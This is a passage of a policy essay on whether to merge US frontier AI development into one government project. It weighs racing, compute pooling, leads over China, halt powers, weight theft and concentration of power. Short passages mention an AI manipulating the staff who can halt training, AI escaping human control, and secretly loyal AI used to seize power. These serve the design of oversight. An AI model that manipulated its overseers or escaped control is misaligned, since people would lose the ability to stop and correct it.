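A company that pauses may lose customers, staff and investors to competitors that continue. Aschenbrenner feared that competition would push all the companies through the most dangerous period at full speed, and that some would neglect safety altogether. A single project would have no domestic competitors to fall behind.

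One reader of Hadshar and Davidson's note argued that fewer projects mean fewer chances of disaster, because every project that builds a very powerful AI runs some risk of building a catastrophically bad one. If five companies each run an independent 2 per cent risk, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.98^5, or 9.6 per cent. A single project could then take larger steps and still be safer, as long as its own risk stayed below 9.6 per cent, almost five times the risk of each company. But the risks are probably not independent. If the companies use similar methods that work either for all of them or for none, merging them removes no risk, and any extra danger from larger steps increases the total risk.

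Hadshar and Davidson thought having no rivals would matter less than it seems. Teams inside one project may still race each other, and regulation could slow several companies without merging them. Competition can also encourage caution, because it gives companies reasons to examine their rivals' systems, to publish safety research to look responsible, and to make safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference. Something similar happened in September 2026, when Anthropic offered to admit outside evaluators and Altman promised within days to do the same.

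Anthropic's own rules suggest the opposite. Since rewriting its scaling policy in February 2026, it no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over competitors. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* reports that Anthropic had hoped the old promise might lead to a treaty or legislation, but neither came. So a developer known for caution decided that it should act differently when rivals are close. Its new rule also implies that a developer with a large lead would be more willing to stop, as supporters of a single project claim.

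Yet both OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down in 2026 with rivals close behind. OpenAI's two pauses totaled 25 days, and Anthropic delayed pre-training its next model by six weeks. Training a single intermediate model with 3.2 times the old frontier's compute, followed by a month of testing and limited use, would take 62 days. Companies seem able to delay for weeks despite competition, but there is no evidence so far that they can delay for several months.

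Many people in the industry want someone to set a common pace. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories of a July statement, including senior executives, had asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. Competition law is one obstacle, because an agreement between rivals to hold back products can look like a cartel. The companies have asked for an antitrust exemption. Townhall's opinion column *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) calls the request dubious and argues that the White House accord should end. A merged project would not need an exemption. Neither would separate companies that obeyed the same law, so this obstacle is as much a reason for common rules as for a merger.

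### Spending a lead

The further ahead of China the US is, the less it needs to hurry. Hadshar and Davidson conclude from this that if pooling chips speeds up American AI, it lengthens the lead, and the project can go more slowly later.

Aschenbrenner made the same point in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He argued that with a healthy lead, the US could give up part of it for safety, perhaps by delaying for six months at a critical stage or by moving a large share of its chips to research on controlling AI. He thought that having a two-year lead rather than a two-month one could easily decide the outcome.

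A two-month lead would almost exactly cover the delay from adding one intermediate model at 3.2 times the old frontier's compute and waiting a month after it. A six-month lead would allow time for models at two and four times the old frontier's compute, with a month after each, and leave two months to spare. A two-year lead would be enough for three intermediate models with 90 days after each, which adds 410 days.

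Pooling compute would also save the project enough time to study intermediate models. Even if it studied three of them for three months each, it would reach the tenfold run slightly before separate companies could.

However, people who propose using a lead to slow down usually want to do so later. Hadshar and Davidson thought the crucial time to pause was between roughly human-level AI and far more capable systems, when the danger becomes extreme and safety research is most valuable. A project following that plan would hurry at first to build up its lead, so it would go straight to the tenfold run and pause afterwards. Intermediate models give warning only if the project also pauses on the way up, and it would have a reason to skip those pauses because each would leave less time for the later one.

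One of the two endings of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes a consolidated effort of this kind. The government gives the leading developer access to other companies' chips, which the developer uses to stay ahead of China while it slows down to make its models safer.

The size of the lead this would create depends on China's response. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, expected one leading company to use about 20 per cent of the world's AI computing power by the end of 2027. His shares for American owners add up to 87 per cent, so pooling them would multiply the leader's computing power by 4.4, in line with Berg and Ho's estimate of four to five. He expected China to have about 12 per cent and to pool it in a national effort. He estimated that only a fifth of the computing power China used in late 2024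 went to AGI development. If that fraction stayed the same, China's AGI developers would have 2.4 per cent of the world's total in 2027.

| Countries that pool their chips | Leading US developer's share | Share for AGI development in China | US advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20% | 2.4% | 8 times |
| China only | 20% | 12% | 1.7 times |
| US only | 87% | 2.4% | 36 times |
| Both | 87% | 12% | 7 times |

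If American pooling provokes China to pool too, the US advantage ends up slightly smaller than if neither had pooled. If China would pool anyway, as Dean assumed, American pooling raises the US advantage from 1.7-fold to sevenfold. Dean expected the world's stock of AI chips to grow 2.25-fold a year. If China's stock grew at that rate, China would need about eight months to close a 1.7-fold gap and nearly two and a half years to close a sevenfold one. These forecasts date from April 2025 and count only chips, including those that serve customers. China could close part of the gap with better or stolen algorithms.

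Hadshar and Davidson listed other reasons pooling might not lengthen the lead. A merged project would probably be more bureaucratic and try fewer ideas. China might also try to slow it down, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips come from.

Even with a longer lead, a project that the government founded to beat China might find it politically harder to stop. The commission that proposed a Manhattan Project for AI wanted a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Aschenbrenner wrote that whoever ran the project would have to build AGI "and to build it fast". According to Hastings-Woodhouse, several Manhattan Project scientists later concluded that inaccurate estimates of German and Soviet progress had driven that project's haste. The scientists accepted a small risk that their first test would ignite the atmosphere.

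Hastings-Woodhouse therefore wants a separate body to estimate China's progress, so that the people building AI cannot exaggerate the threat to justify going faster. As an example of a false alarm, she cites the panic about a "Sputnik moment" after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Later analysis suggested that anyone extrapolating existing trends could have predicted R1's performance.

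### The power to order a halt

Aschenbrenner thought regulation would be too slow for a period in which AI might change every week. He imagined officials considering a three-month delay in training the next model because of ambiguous signs that it could be dangerous, then learning that China had stolen their current model and was racing ahead. He wanted a clear chain of command for such decisions. He was not confident that a government project would make them well, but he thought leaving them to start-ups would be worse.

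The same chain of command could order the project to go faster. President Trump vowed on 29 September 2026 never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. A few days earlier, he had said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". Jay Clayton, who leads the Super Intelligence Force, has also rejected a pause. If the US had pooled its chips in 2026, these officials would probably have made the final decision on a tenfold run.

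The government's record with Anthropic is mixed. According to ExoBrain (2026), a weekly newsletter, the Pentagon gave the company until February 27, 2026 to allow unrestricted military use of its models. If it didn't, the Pentagon might declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk and use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the government might use the same law to create a central project. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* reported that later that spring the White House asked Anthropic not to widen access to Mythos Preview. Officials worried that the model's hacking skills would reach the wrong people and that Anthropic would not have enough chips left to serve the government.

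Both disputes show that officials can loosen or tighten a developer's limits, depending on what they want at the time, though neither concerned the size or pace of training. With several companies, an impatient official has to overcome several refusals, and a cautious one has to stop several training runs instead of one.

### Protecting models from theft

A model's weights are the parameter values that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model. If China stole them, the US would have a smaller lead, and so less time to scale carefully. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated all the leading American laboratories. Aschenbrenner thought that without help from the intelligence agencies, no private company could withstand a determined Chinese effort to steal its weights. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a similar conclusion from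 RAND, a research organisation.

Hadshar and Davidson agreed that a single project would be harder to steal from, because it would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them. But it would also be a more attractive target, so attacks might be more serious and start earlier. They expected the government to be able to supply or require strong security at several companies. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* (2026) lists some of what the government could contribute, such as classified intelligence and secure computing environments. One reader of Hadshar and Davidson's note argued that security across several projects is only as good as security at the weakest, and that more people would be able to leak secrets. But another said the note should compare projects at the same level of capability, not on the same date, because a pooled project would reach dangerous capabilities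 sooner and have less time to build its defences.

Strong security can also discourage the steps that give warning. Every intermediate model that staff or outside partners use is another target, and wider use creates more ways to steal it. Managers who thought mainly about theft would have a reason to train fewer models and show them to fewer people.

### Rules for the project and who would enforce them

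Hastings-Woodhouse does not say whether the government should centralise AI development, but she proposes rules for a project if it does. One clear advantage she sees over competing companies is that the project could set a single list of danger thresholds without the risk that a less careful rival would gain by ignoring them.

She wants technical staff to start reporting dangerous abilities well below the level at which development would stop, so that leaders have time to prepare. But the reports would go to the leaders who chose the size of the training run.

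Inspectors general, who audit federal agencies, could provide a more independent check. The defence secretary must send Congress the inspectors' findings twice a year, and the law requires publication within 60 days, except for material that could harm national security. A 100-day run could start and finish between two of these reports. Hastings-Woodhouse also doubts that existing auditors know enough about AI, and suggests appointing a special inspector general, like the one who monitored the reconstruction of Afghanistan.

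Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run by telling one designated colleague. That colleague would have no contact with the model, so that it could not manipulate them. The person who asked for the halt might have to justify it to the compliance and risk teams within an hour. If the threat seemed credible, the question would go to the project's board, which would make the final decision on restarting. Similarly, any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop it. The president could also order a halt, but only through the same colleague, because the data centre would have no outside connections.

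Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that a spy could use this power for sabotage. She describes a weaker version in which staff can only request a pause, and reviewers must respond quickly. The stronger version needs no enforcement at first because the run stops immediately, but any longer pause depends on managers and a board who may be impatient to restart.

Firm thresholds can also distort risk assessments. Holden Karnofsky, who helped create Anthropic's scaling policy, said that the policy's earlier commitments had created pressure to underplay models' abilities in internal risk assessments, according to Transformer. A government project with strict thresholds could put the same pressure on its staff. It would also have no domestic competitors whose results might show that an assessment had understated a model's abilities.

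The board is the strongest of these safeguards. Hastings-Woodhouse wants it to consist of technical experts under civilian leadership, with power from Congress to forbid training a large model at a new level of compute. The precedents are mostly weaker. The Interim Committee, which dealt with nuclear policy in 1945, could only advise the president. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board can require the Department of Energy to respond to its recommendations, but not to follow them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission does make binding rules, but President Trump dismissed one of its five members, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025, so legal authority may not protect a board if the president can remove its members.

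Finally, the project would need approval before and after pre-training, before staff use the model, and whenever the model gets access to more systems or data. Each time, the technical team would present a safety case, and a supermajority of the board would have to agree. If the board had five members and needed a two-thirds majority, two opponents could block a run.

For a tenfold run, the vote before pre-training matters most. The board would have results only from the old frontier model, and the team would have to show that a model with ten times the compute was safe to train. Existing methods cannot forecast entirely new abilities that far ahead. A board that applied the standard strictly would reject the run and approve a smaller increase in compute, so the project would train intermediate models after all.

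Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's. She concludes that pauses are likely, that her rules would delay AGI, and that the project should accept the delay. She also warns that fear of adversaries could lead the project to accept some risk of catastrophe when test results are unclear.

Other governments could enforce limits that the US president cannot remove. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes that the US and eight allies hold a temporary monopoly on AGI, which would give them time to slow down or pause for a few months. Leaders of all nine countries would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres.

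The draft treaty leaves a gap in its safeguards against a sudden jump, because the size of the next training run is not among the major decisions that need a two-thirds majority. Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, and the US would have 52 per cent of the votes. The US could therefore approve a tenfold run alone, unless the project's scaling policy, which does need a supermajority, prevented it. The proposal's author has become more hesitant about the idea, partly because they increasingly believe that ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make AI safe.

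### Concentration of power

Hadshar and Davidson concluded, very tentatively, that centralising development in a single project would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. The project would have no Western competitor to make it sell its best models, and it would work more closely with one government. Fewer outsiders would have the expertise to expose misconduct. At worst, a small group could use the project to seize power, perhaps with AI systems that were secretly loyal to them. Laws could limit the project, but leaders could repeal or ignore them more easily than companies can escape competition.

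A single project would also face less outside criticism of how carefully it scales, because the experts best able to recognise a reckless training run work at rival developers, and a merger would bring many of them under the project's authority.

Some of the assumptions behind this verdict look weaker than they did in 2024. Hadshar and Davidson thought it "pretty feasible" to regulate the harmful effects of racing between Western companies, but Congress had passed no binding rule by early December 2026. They had named this as one way they might be wrong. They also put the chance of catastrophe from AI that escapes human control below 10 per cent. Some readers replied that the whole verdict depends on this figure, because if AI is likely to escape control, how carefully people build it matters more than who owns it.

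### A smaller project or a slower one

Hadshar and Davidson suggested a possible compromise, which an online comment on their note developed further. One project would do pre-training, test for catastrophic risks, and do only the post-training those tasks require. No other organisation could increase the effective compute used in pre-training. More than five companies would adapt the project's models, sell access to them, and check their safety for particular uses. The project would have much less power than a full monopoly, and the companies would have no reason to race each other in pre-training.

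This arrangement would also let outsiders use the project's models, which could reveal problems that its own tests missed. It would not prevent a tenfold step, though, unless the project's charter limited the size of each increase. Companies that could not enlarge the base model might still race by using more compute in post-training, since Grok 4 used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training.

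Other proposals would control the pace without a merger. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends rules for automated AI research that focus on serious and irreversible harms, though it notes that progress could still be much faster than today's. A Townhall column proposes that each developer use at least 75 per cent of its computing power to serve users. Applied to a pooled project, this rule would limit the largest run to a quarter of the chips. If companies now give 30 per cent of their chips to their largest run, the pooled project's largest run would be only 3.3 to 4.2 times larger than theirs. The column proposes the quota to stop companies racing to automate AI research, but it would also rule out a run of ordinary length ten times larger than today's.

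A merger might also slow AI so much that no jump occurred. One reader of the note pointed to nuclear fusion, where many groups were learning quickly in the 1960s until the field centralised and progress became very slow. The reader added that the Manhattan Project does not show that centralising speeds up progress, because almost nobody in the West had been working on a bomb before it began. Another reader replied that fusion needed better magnets and electronics, so the difficulty of the problem probably caused the centralisation. The first answered that supporters of one reactor design, the tokamak, had won most of the funding for about half a century with a plan to build ever larger machines, so better designs may have gone unexplored.

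If the fusion story is right, it is only partly reassuring. A merged AI project might also try fewer ideas, which would slow improvement in algorithms. But the supply of chips would not shrink, and managers with few new ideas might devote even more chips to scaling up their existing method. Even with no improvement in algorithms, ten times the compute would be equivalent to about ten months of recent progress.
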